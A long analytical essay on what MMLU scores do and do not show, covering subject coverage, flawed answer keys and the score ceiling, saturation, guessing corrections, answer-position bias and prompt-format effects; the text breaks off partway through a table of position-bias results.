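*ArabicMMLU* (2024), built from another region's exams, has a very different mix of subjects. It has 14,575 questions, about as many as MMLU. About 15% are on Islamic Studies, while World Religions, which covers Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Jainism, makes up 1.2% of MMLU. Another 1,214 questions come from driving tests, which MMLU has no subject for. A model could score well on MMLU and know little about the traffic rules, school curriculum or court system of most countries.

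MMLU also has no subject for literature, music, art, education or geology, and electrical engineering is the only branch of engineering with its own subject. The Miscellaneous subject may include some questions on these fields.

MMLU tests knowledge of facts about practical work better than the ability to do it. One Clinical Knowledge question asks how many times to try inserting a tube into a patient's vein before handing over to a senior colleague. Someone could know the number and still be unable to insert the tube. Likewise, a chatbot that answers questions about law and medicine correctly may still be bad at drafting a contract or questioning a patient about vague symptoms. Other benchmarks often have the same limitation. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English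 request.

The questions date from 2020 or earlier, so a model could answer all of them correctly without knowing about anything that has happened since. Cohere's annotators also found that only 2.4% of the questions had answers that change over time. Since every answer is a letter, the score can't show whether a model can explain a diagnosis or keep a long argument consistent.

MMLU also has no pictures or sound, because the language models of 2020 couldn't process them. Hendrycks and colleagues expected later tests to add them. The Professional Medicine questions can't include X-rays, for example, even though reading them is part of medicine.

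### Whether a sample is enough

One argument is that it's unfair to criticise MMLU for omitting geology, because every exam leaves out most of its subject. A medical board exam covers a small fraction of all diseases, and we still trust doctors who pass. MMLU also has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, far more than any human exam contains.

The comparison works only if the questions are a fair sample of some larger set. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the full range of possible questions first, then sampling from it at random or in fixed proportions. Most of MMLU's questions are ones that students could find free online, and exam questions have peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that contest wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

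Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects particular choices. They compare benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world and has a room just for carrots. Their examples are GLUE and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled images), which they call "samples of convenience".

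That description fits MMLU well, but the argument about finite datasets goes too far. A poll of a thousand voters is also finite, and it can predict an election quite accurately because pollsters know who the voters are. Nobody has a list of everything there is to know, so an MMLU score can estimate how well a model answers similar exam questions, but not what share of all knowledge the model has.

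Even that estimate is less precise than one based on 14,042 questions drawn independently at random, which would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at a score of 93%. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* argues that the effective sample size is closer to 57, because questions in the same subject share topics, sources and authors.

The better defence is that a model that learned anatomy, contract law and Mesoamerican prehistory from general text has probably learned some geology and music history from the same text, since developers have little reason to filter those subjects out. A high score is therefore decent evidence of knowledge in neighbouring subjects that MMLU doesn't cover. The inference is weaker if a developer trained the model specifically on MMLU-style material, and weaker again for topics with little written about them online.

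The 57 subjects mainly cover a fairly specific kind of knowledge, the kind that schools, universities and professional bodies examine, mostly in the United States, and that can be tested in a short written question. That is still far more than any one person knows. It is reasonable to expect a model with a high score to do well on an unfamiliar American nursing exam, but the score is much weaker evidence that it knows tenancy law in Lagos.

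## Wrong answer keys and the highest score that knowledge can earn

The second premise is that the answer keys are right. A few wrong keys hardly mattered when the best score was 44%, but they matter much more now that the leading models score around 94%, because some of the answers still marked wrong may reflect faults in the test.

Complaints began in 2023. The YouTube channel AI Explained, while testing a prompting method called SmartGPT, found items with missing context, ambiguous options or wrong keys. Daniel Erenrich wrote a blog post that year about how often MMLU was wrong. One person replied that almost every dataset has some bad labels, that MMLU's share was probably only 1% or 2%, and that these errors would matter more as models approached 100%. The guess was quite accurate for wrong keys, but items can also be faulty in other ways.

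### MMLU-Redux

*Are We Done with MMLU?* introduced MMLU-Redux, the most thorough check so far. Fourteen annotators reviewed 5,700 items, 100 chosen at random from each subject. They first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the key matched it. They also searched for each item's original source. If they found it, they consulted its answer but still used their own judgement. Otherwise, they looked for evidence in places such as textbooks and government websites.

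They sorted the faults into five types. The shares below are estimates for the whole test.

| Fault | Example | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | A biology item refers to "question 15" for details about some squirrels, but question 15 isn't there | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | An astronomy item prints $10^{16}$ as 1016 | 0.44% |
| No correct option | Some chemistry items had five options, and whoever cut the list to four removed the correct one | 0.62% |
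| Several correct options | A logic item accepts $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ and rejects $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$, which means the same | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | To prevent Ebola outbreaks, the key recommends sending EU and US army teams to West Africa, while the source recommends rebuilding medical infrastructure and training staff | 1.42% |

Together these come to 6.49%, or roughly 910 of the 14,042 test items. The annotators found faults in 338 of the 5,700 sampled items, or 5.9%. The estimate for the full test is higher mainly because Professional Law is very large and unusually faulty, with problems in 18 of its 100 sampled items. Professional Law accounts for about 30% of the estimated faults.

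*Are We Done with MMLU?* also gives an often-quoted figure of more than 9%. It doesn't fit the counts for the 57 subjects and seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper that covered only 30. Even the 6.49% is imprecise, because much of it depends on 100 law items. Given sampling error alone, the true share could easily be between about 5.5% and 7.5%.

The faults are unevenly spread. In Virology, 57 of the 100 sampled items were flawed, and 33 of those had the wrong key. Many of these 33 were easy questions, such as what to call a disease that suddenly emerges and spreads worldwide, so the errors probably arose when someone copied the answers from the textbook's website. College Chemistry had 21 wrong keys. These two subjects contain half of the wrong keys in the sample. Nine subjects, including Philosophy, Prehistory and Medical Genetics, had no faults. Professional Medicine,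 the source of the calcium item, had one, a question with a missing photograph.

The annotators' standard was fairly strict, so an item they marked as flawed may still be answerable. Many law items, for instance, don't say which country's law applies, but a student preparing for an American bar exam would assume American law and might have no trouble. *Are We Done with MMLU?* also acknowledges that the annotators' biases may have affected their decisions.

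### Wrong keys that twelve models found

Checking 14,042 items by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using models instead. Early results were poor. The best method in *Are We Done with MMLU?* was to give Claude 3 Opus relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and ask whether each item was sound. It caught about 83% of the flawed items, but most of the items it flagged were fine.

A newer approach is to give the test to many strong models and examine the items where they all disagree with the key. Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this in a preprint dated 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU items to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 items, all 12 models chose the same option, which differed from the key.

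The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the two items left, one had no fully correct option, and for the second, experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer.

One item was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because GDP measures what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumer spending and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so GDP doesn't change.

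Sixty-three in 5,406 is 1.2%, much less than the 6.49% from MMLU-Redux, but MMLU-Redux counts every kind of fault, including vague questions that a good student could still answer. Yue and Vance's method can detect a fault only if it leads 12 models to the same alternative answer, which a question that refers to a missing equation is unlikely to do. The closest comparison is with the 1.42% of items that MMLU-Redux classes as having a wrong key.

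Even as an estimate of wrong keys alone, 1.2% is too low. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 items, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of those keys. Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 known ones gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1%. If the models unanimously oppose about 40% of wrong keys in general, as they did with the known ones, there would be nearly 160, or 2.9%.

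That estimate is rough. Unanimity probably works best on the most obvious mistakes, which would mean more remain hidden. On the other hand, the annotators may have changed a few keys that were right.

There is similar evidence from medicine. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, and every model missed the same 107. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys for all 107 and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

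Agreement between models doesn't prove that their answer is right, because models make many of the same mistakes. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight models all chose the same answer on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical exam set, but 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. So it was important that Yue and Vance reviewed the disputed items rather than just counting the models' votes.

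### Whether the faults change the rankings

Removing the flawed questions can change a subject score substantially. The Virology score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, rose from 56% to 91%. The original score had made the model appear to know little about viruses.

Changes in rank are less convincing. *Are We Done with MMLU?* stresses that the model Palmyra X v3 rose from fourth to first in Virology after the flawed questions were removed. But only 43 questions remained, and the ten models compared got between 36 and 40 of them right, so one or two questions could move a model several places.

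Another result, GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality, can't be right. It falls from 0.91 to 0.43 when the 17 flawed items out of 100 are removed. Even if GPT-4 had got all 17 right, it would have 74 correct answers out of the remaining 83, or 89%. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and the most likely cause seems to be a mistake in the calculation or the table.

Evidence from other tests is mixed on whether faulty questions change how models rank. In *From Small to Large*, leaving out the doubtful medical questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed their order. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), which uses statistics to look for bad items, reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after another benchmark was revised. This can happen when most models score close together and the faults hurt one of them in particular.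 On MMLU, wrong keys distort absolute scores much more than the order of models that are several points apart.

### What it means to agree with a bad item

*Are We Done with MMLU?* found that some models did as well on the flawed items in Professional Law and Formal Logic as on the sound ones, or better. It suggests that the models may have memorised these items during training. This explanation assumes that nobody could earn the point on a flawed item by knowing the subject.

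The type of fault offers a simpler explanation. We can work out how GPT-4o did on the flawed items by comparing its scores with and without them:

| Subject | Flawed items in 100 | Most common fault | Score on sound items | Score on flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | Wrong key (33) | 91% | 30% |
| College Chemistry | 25 | Wrong key (21) | 71% | 32% |
| Logical Fallacies | 26 | Unclear question (14) | 99% | 62% |
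| Professional Law | 18 | Several correct options (11) | 70% | 72% |

GPT-4o did badly where most of the faults were wrong keys, as we would expect from a model that knew the subject. In Professional Law, the most common fault was having more than one correct option, which also accounts for 9 of the 13 flawed items in Formal Logic. The keyed option in such an item is still correct, so a knowledgeable model has a good chance of choosing it.

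Unclear questions are often easy to repair. One Logical Fallacies item reads "All things that are spoiled are inedible. Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." The instruction to name the fallacy is missing, but a reader can guess it because the options are names of fallacies.

Matching a wrong key is more suspicious. In College Chemistry, only four of the flawed items had a fault other than a wrong key. GPT-4o scored eight points on the flawed items, so at least four came from matching wrong keys. Either memory or luck could explain this. GPT-4o missed 29% of the sound chemistry items. If it erred at the same rate on the items with wrong keys, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, about two of its answers would match the key by chance, which isn't far from four.

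Memorised answers would be easier to detect in Virology. About a third of its answer keys are wrong, so a model can't score much above 67% without matching some of the wrong ones. The ten models in the comparison scored between 53% and 56%. If a new model scored 90% on the uncorrected Virology items, it would almost certainly have learned the answer key.

### The ceiling

These faults limit how high a test-taker can score through knowledge. Someone who knew every answer in all 57 subjects would get 93.5% if she lost the point on every flawed item, and 96.8% if she lost it on half of them.

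A more careful estimate uses the five types of fault. Let $f_t$ be the share of items with fault $t$, and $q_t$ the chance that she picks the keyed option anyway:

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - \sum_t f_t \,(1 - q_t)$$

$q_t$ is 0 for a wrong key, 1/4 when no option is correct, because she has to guess, and 1/2 when two options are correct. These three types of error lower her score by about 2.7 points in total. The effect of unclear questions or options is harder to judge. If she can always work out what the examiner meant, the ceiling is 97.3%. If she can only guess, she loses another 2.2 points and the ceiling falls to 95.2%. The extra wrong keys that Yue and Vance found would lower it by perhaps another half a point.

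So the highest score that knowledge can earn is probably about 95% to 97%. Claude Fable 5.1's average of 94.0% on the multilingual version, which presumably keeps most of the original answer keys, is only one to three points lower. Under the same assumptions about the flawed questions, a model with that score would answer roughly 96% to 99% of the sound questions correctly.

Wrong keys only slightly weaken the argument that a high score shows knowledge. They usually take points away from test-takers who know the answer, while someone guessing at random has a one-in-four chance either way. A model that scores 94% most likely knows slightly more of the tested material than its score suggests, provided its points came from knowledge.

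Above the ceiling, a higher score is weaker evidence of broad knowledge, so 99% on the uncorrected test would be less convincing than 96%. The lookup table from the second section would score 100% because it reproduces the wrong keys along with the correct ones.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect keys, a score would have some random error, because a different set of questions on the same subjects would give a slightly different result. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

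$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.25 percentage points on the full test and 3 points on a subject with 100 items. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, or half a point on the full test and 6 points on the subject. The margin on the difference between two models is larger still. In College Chemistry, which has 100 items, one model would need to beat another by about 8 points before we could rule out chance with much confidence.

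This is a little too pessimistic when both models answer the same items. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. If exactly one model is right on a share $d$ of the items, the standard error of the difference is approximately $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ at 4%, the standard error is 0.17 points on the full test, so a gap of 0.4 points would just about count as real. This calculation requires both models' answers to every item. Mai and Liang publish these for the models they test, but a company announcement usually gives only the total score.

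In another way, the formula is too optimistic, because items in the same subject aren't really independent.

Equal scores also do not mean equal knowledge. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that top models with similar scores disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and the graduate science test GPQA. The disagreement on MMLU must be smaller, because two models that both score 93% can give different answers to at most 14% of the questions, or almost 2,000, and only if they never miss the same one.

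### Saturation

When the best models are this close to each other and to the ceiling, the test is *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest score that seems attainable. If they are bunched at a low score, the test has only stagnated, and a new kind of model might pull ahead.

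Akhtar and colleagues measure the bunching with an index. They take the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio $R$, and calculate

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and near 0 when it is large. Of the 60 language benchmarks the researchers studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

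The index depends heavily on how it counts test items. Very large tests have tiny standard errors, which would make them look unsaturated almost automatically, so Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root. MMLU's 14,042 items are therefore treated as about 118. If the top five models on a test of MMLU's size scored between 92.5% and 94.0%, the index would be about 0.81, which is high. With the full 14,042 items, it would be practically zero.

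When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. So the index is useful for comparing benchmarks, but it can't settle whether any particular one is saturated. The square root isn't unreasonable for MMLU, though, given the earlier argument that its items provide only about as much information as 57 independent ones.

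Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the raw trend was weak. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to show much. Free-form answers didn't help either, and that comparison was much more balanced, with 31 free-form benchmarks and 28 with fixed options.

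Saturation isn't necessarily bad news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may bunch at the top of a valid test because they can do the task. That is at least part of the explanation for MMLU, since the best scores are so close to what a perfect test-taker could get.

The remaining gaps between top models mean very little. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 0.4 points over Fable 5 could be chance. Its lead of 1.5 points over Opus 5 is harder to dismiss as chance, but flawed items could account for most of it. If one model guessed the intended answer on 60% of the flawed items and another on 40%, the first would gain 1.3 points without knowing more about the 57 subjects.

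Comparisons between companies need a wider margin, because companies often run the test differently. In Mai and Liang's reruns, 16 of the 25 scores differed from the developers' own figures by at least a point, and the largest difference was 5.0 points, for Claude 2.1. A two-point gap between scores announced by two companies is therefore weak evidence that the higher-scoring model knows more. The gap of roughly ten points between GPT-4 and the current leaders is too large to be explained by differences in how the test was run.

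## Guessing, answer order and prompt format

The third premise is that lucky guesses, answer order and prompt format add little to a model's score. This is mostly true of the leading models, partly because a model that scores 94% has few questions left to guess on.

### Correcting for guessing

Under the know-or-guess model, someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers also gets a quarter of the rest by luck. Their accuracy $a$ is therefore $k + (1-k)/4$, and solving for $k$ gives the standard correction for guessing:

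$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

| Test-taker | Score | Share known | Points from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | 12.7% | 21.8 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 25.2% | 18.7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 81.9% | 4.5 |
| A leading model in 2026 | 94.0% | 92.0% | 2.0 |

Correcting for guessing lowers early scores a lot but recent ones very little. It widens every gap between models by a third, so it never changes their ranking.

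MMLU is long enough that someone who guessed on all 14,042 items would almost always score between 24% and 26%, so guessing alone can't explain a score of 40%.

The formula treats an item with a wrong answer key as one the model doesn't know. It probably corrects too much for models near the top, because faulty items make up much of what they miss.

### Partial knowledge

A bigger problem is that people often half know an answer. A student who has forgotten which artery supplies the parathyroid glands may still rule out two of the four options in the calcium item, which raises her chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

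Suppose a test-taker knows a share $k$ of the answers, narrows a further share $h$ down to two options, and guesses blindly on the rest. The correction then gives $k + h/3$ instead of $k$. With $k$ at 60% and $h$ at 20%, the score is 75% and the corrected figure is 66.7%. The extra credit seems reasonable, because ruling out options takes some knowledge. But full knowledge of a few items and partial knowledge of many can produce the same corrected figure. Someone who narrowed every item down to two options would score 50%, the same as someone who knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, and both would have a corrected figure of 33.3%.

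Misconceptions cause the opposite error. GPT-3 chose 23 chromosomes instead of 46 because the wrong answer was attractive. On such items a model does worse than chance, so the formula that corrects for guessing subtracts points for lucky guesses the model didn't make.

The probabilities a model assigns to the four options can show partial knowledge that its chosen letter does not. They are most informative if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If a calibrated model either knew each answer or guessed at random among the four options, its confidence in its chosen answer would always be either 100% or 25%.

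In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) recorded the probabilities that 20 models gave their answers. Meta's Llama-2-70B gave its chosen answers an average probability of 61% and got 64% right, while its chat version gave 81% and got 59% right. The base model's averages were close, though it may still have been miscalibrated at some levels of confidence. The chat version was clearly overconfident. Several other chat models showed the same pattern, so chat training may make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are right.

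The same data show how the models answered when they were unsure. Zheng and colleagues corrected for the models' preference for certain answer letters, using a method explained below, and this changed 9.7% of Llama-2-70B's answers. The model had given its original answers to those questions an average probability of only 35%. The original answer was right 30% of the time and the new one 32%, so one of the two was right in 62% of cases, compared with 50% for two different options picked at random. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the correction changed 4% of answers, and one of the two was right in 75% of cases. On these questions, GPT-3.5 had often narrowed the choice to two options and then picked between them for a poor reason.

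*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used 40 MMLU subjects, with the options shuffled, to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to state its confidence in its answers. One version learned from how often the model got each item right over repeated tries, a measure that includes lucky guesses. The other learned from an estimate that a small program made from the model's internal state. The second version had about a fifth of the first's calibration error and did better on items that the model got right only some of the time. The internal state apparently carries information about half-known answers that a single answer letter can't convey.

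### Favourite letters and favourite places

*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer an option for its letter or its place in the list, regardless of what it says. A model may give the letter A a higher probability than D whatever the options are, or it may favor the option that comes first or last. These two sources of bias are hard to tell apart on an ordinary test because A always comes first.

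To measure the combined effect, Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A and ran the test, then did the same for B, C and D. They gave no worked examples and left out the roughly 3% of items whose options refer to each other ("both A and B"). The last column is the average of the four versions.

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
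| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 53.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

LLaMA-30B normally scored 14 points below GPT-3.5, but it scored higher than GPT-3.5 when every correct answer was A. On a sample where A, B, C and D were correct equally often, it chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. Models from the same family favoured different letters despite having the same training data, so this bias can't simply reflect how often each letter is correct in that data.

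Zheng and colleagues tested whether models prefer certain letters or certain positions by first scrambling the labels, so that the first option might carry the letter C, and then removing them. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the items whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. GPT-3.5's bias was 5.5 points on the normal test, 5.1 with scrambled labels and 1.0 with none, so most of it was a preference for letters. Without labels, LLaMA-30B's bias fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, so position clearly mattered for them.

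*When Benchmarks are Targets* ran a similar test with rare symbols, such as a section sign, instead of letters. The models were still biased towards certain options, and shuffling either the symbols or the option texts changed that bias unpredictably. Both sources of bias seem to be real, and their relative strength probably depends on the model.

### Zheng and colleagues' correction

The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different places and average the results. Four rotations are enough to put every option at every letter once, but they quadruple the cost. Zheng and colleagues' cheaper method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two things, the model's general liking for that letter and its belief in the option printed beside it:

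$$P_{\text{observed}}(\ell) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\ell) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option at } \ell)$$

PriDe runs the model on all four rotations of the answer options for a small sample of items, such as 5%, and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Each option appears once at every letter, so the content of the options affects all four averages equally, and the differences between the averages reflect the model's general bias toward each letter. For the other items, PriDe runs the model once per question and divides each letter's probability by that bias.

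Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.35 to C and 0.15 to D on one question, and its general probabilities for those letters, regardless of the question, are 0.34, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.17. Dividing the first set by the second gives about 1.18, 0.37, 1.59 and 0.88, so the answer changes from A to C. The model had picked A mostly because of its bias toward that letter.

This correction takes 15% more computation than a normal run. Across the 20 models, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points without worked examples and 0.7 points with five. Running all four rotations on every item raised accuracy by 4.9 points without examples. Some of that larger gain probably has little to do with the answer letters, since averaging four answers also reduces random mistakes. Still, corrected answers went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. On average, then,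 position bias lowered these models' scores below what their knowledge could have earned.

### What a favourite letter can earn

A letter preference could inflate a score only if MMLU's correct answers favoured the same letter. Zheng and colleagues counted them:

| Correct letter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items | 22.9% | 24.7% | 25.5% | 26.9% |

Always answering D would score 26.9%, which is 1.9 points more than random guessing, and 31.1% in the social sciences. A is correct about two points less often than the expected 25%, which would be very unlikely with this many items if the correct answers had been placed at random, as some descriptions of MMLU say they were. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that more than 95% of the items list their options in a logical order, such as from the smallest number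 to the largest. That would explain why the correct answers aren't spread evenly across the letters.

The uneven split of correct answers among A, B, C and D adds very little to a good model's score. A model that answers 92% of the questions correctly without guessing and always picks D for the rest scores about 0.15 percentage points higher than if it guessed the rest at random.

We can also put a limit on what a biased model gains. Let $e_\ell$ be its accuracy when every correct answer is at letter $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ the real share of items with that letter. If the items at each letter are about equally hard, the score on the real test is roughly

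$$\text{score} \approx \sum_\ell w_\ell \, e_\ell$$

If the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters, a model's expected score would be the average of its scores on the four rigged versions, each of which puts every correct answer under one letter. For every model in the table, that average is within about a point of the original score. With the actual share of correct answers under each letter, the score can differ from the average by at most 2.4% of the gap between the model's best and worst letters. Falcon-40B-Instruct strongly preferred D, the most common correct letter, and had a gap of 31 points, yet this preference could have added no more than about 0.7 points to its score. The rigged tests show that letter preference affected many of the early models' answers but hardly inflated their published scores.

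### Shuffling the options

In a gentler test, Gupta and colleagues made two versions of MMLU by randomly shuffling the options of every item. They gave the original and both shuffled versions to ten open models, with the usual five worked examples. A model got credit for an item only if it answered correctly both before and after a shuffle, because someone who knows an answer should choose it wherever it appears. They averaged the resulting scores over the two shuffles.

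All ten models scored lower on this measure. Falcon-40B-Instruct fell from 54.7% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 27.2%. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as a sign of serious fragility.

However, this joint score can never exceed the original one. A model has to get an item right in the original order to have any chance of credit, and then has to get it right again. Even a test-taker with no position bias at all would lose points, because a lucky guess rarely succeeds twice. Under the know-or-guess model, a guess is right in both orders one time in sixteen, so the expected joint score is

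$$k + \frac{1-k}{16} = 1.25\,a - 0.25$$

We can compare this prediction with what Gupta and colleagues observed:

| Model | Original score | Predicted joint score | Observed joint score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 2.6 |
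| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 61.3 | 58.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 2.6 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 1.6 |

Most of each fall comes from how the measure treats lucky guesses. Falcon-40B-Instruct lost 14.9 points, and guessing alone would account for 11.3 of them. The most dramatic result was on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, where Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 38.9% to 22.2%, close to the 23.6% that the formula for guessing predicts. Models already did badly on these subjects, so more of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

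The remainder, between 0 and 3.6 points, measures how many more of a model's right answers depended on the original answer order than blind guessing would predict. Favouring one letter on unknown items doesn't increase it, because a model that always answers C on those items is still right on about a quarter of them in each version and about a sixteenth in both.

Partial knowledge also lowers the observed score. If a model narrows a share $h$ of the items down to two options and chooses between them by their order, its score falls $h/8$ below the prediction. To explain Llama-2-70B's remaining 2.5-point gap, this would have to happen on 20% of the items, which is plausible for a model of its level.

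Memorising the correct letters would increase the remainder much faster. A model that had memorised only the letter for a share $r$ of the items would leave a remainder of $0.75r$, so memorising the letters for less than 5% of the test would be enough to produce even Falcon-40B-Instruct's 3.6 points. Losing the logical order of the options may also contribute, since a jumbled list of numbers is slightly harder to use. Research on human exams suggests that this affects weaker students most. The ten models' results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and shuffling can't detect a model that remembers the text of the right answer.

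### Prompts and scoring methods

How people run the test can affect scores far more than the order of the options, at least for older models. In the 2023 dispute over LLaMA's low score, for example, Hugging Face traced the 15-point gap largely to the choice between scoring letters and scoring full answers. A user in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* instead blamed the way the testing program split text into tokens and called the ranking unfair to LLaMA.

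The scoring method also changed the order of the models. With full-text scoring, Falcon-40B led LLaMA-65B by 52.7% to 48.8%. With letter scoring, LLaMA-65B got 63.6% and even the smaller LLaMA-30B got 58.4%, both ahead of Falcon's 55.8%. But GPT-NeoX-20B, an early open model from EleutherAI, did worse with letters, scoring 26.2%, about what guessing would produce, compared with 33.3% with full text.

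After correcting for guessing, LLaMA-65B has learned an estimated 51% of the answers by one method and 32% by the other. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the estimates are 2% and 11%. The models' knowledge didn't change between runs, so at least one estimate for each model is badly off. GPT-NeoX-20B had probably learned some answers but couldn't match them to letters. A low score can easily result from a format that a model handles badly, but a format is less likely to supply answers the model hasn't learned.

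*When Benchmarks are Targets* compared the rankings of 11 open models across more than 20 variations of MMLU. Changing the scoring method, replacing the answer letters with rare symbols or fixing the position of the right answer moved models by up to eight places. Smaller edits, such as dropping the subject's name from the prompt or writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

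The rank changes are less alarming than they sound. In one experiment, researchers shuffled the answer options in three subjects after checking that this was safe. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, but roughly four in five pairs of models stayed in the same order, and the typical change in score was about 3 points. The three subjects have only 300 items in total, so each score had a standard error of nearly 3 points. Several models were almost tied, so any small disturbance would have reordered them.

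Another of its results, a drop in accuracy of between 12 and 28 points when all five worked examples had the same correct letter, looks like a mistake. The lower scores come from those three hard subjects, while the baselines appear to come from the whole test. Mistral-7B scored between 35% and 43% with the lopsided examples, compared with a baseline of 62%, but it had scored about 39% on the same three subjects with no examples. The lopsided examples probably had little effect.

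Mai and Liang at Stanford ran every model with the same prompts, which removes some of this noise. All eight closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open models scored half a point higher on average. Companies with closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their scores, which outsiders often couldn't check because the companies published few details. But a standard prompt can also put some models at a disadvantage. Claude 2.1, for example, accepted only prompts in Anthropic's own dialogue format, so Mai and Liang had to adapt theirs.

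### Newer models

Shuffling affects more recent models less. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options in all 14,042 test items and compared scores before and after, which avoids the drop built into a joint score. They used F1, a measure close to accuracy on this test. GPT-4o scored 0.83 in both orders without examples, and went from 0.84 to 0.83 with five. The smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 0.76 to 0.73 without examples but rose from 0.74 to 0.75 with them. Guan and colleagues call the MMLU results inconclusive, but they found clearer order effects on tasks with longer texts, such as choosing the better of two essay-length answers.

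The best recent evidence comes from *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test of moving every correct answer to one letter. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst letters. The models ran without their long-reasoning modes, but in two columns the prompt told them to work through each question before answering.

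| Model | Letter only | Letter only, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
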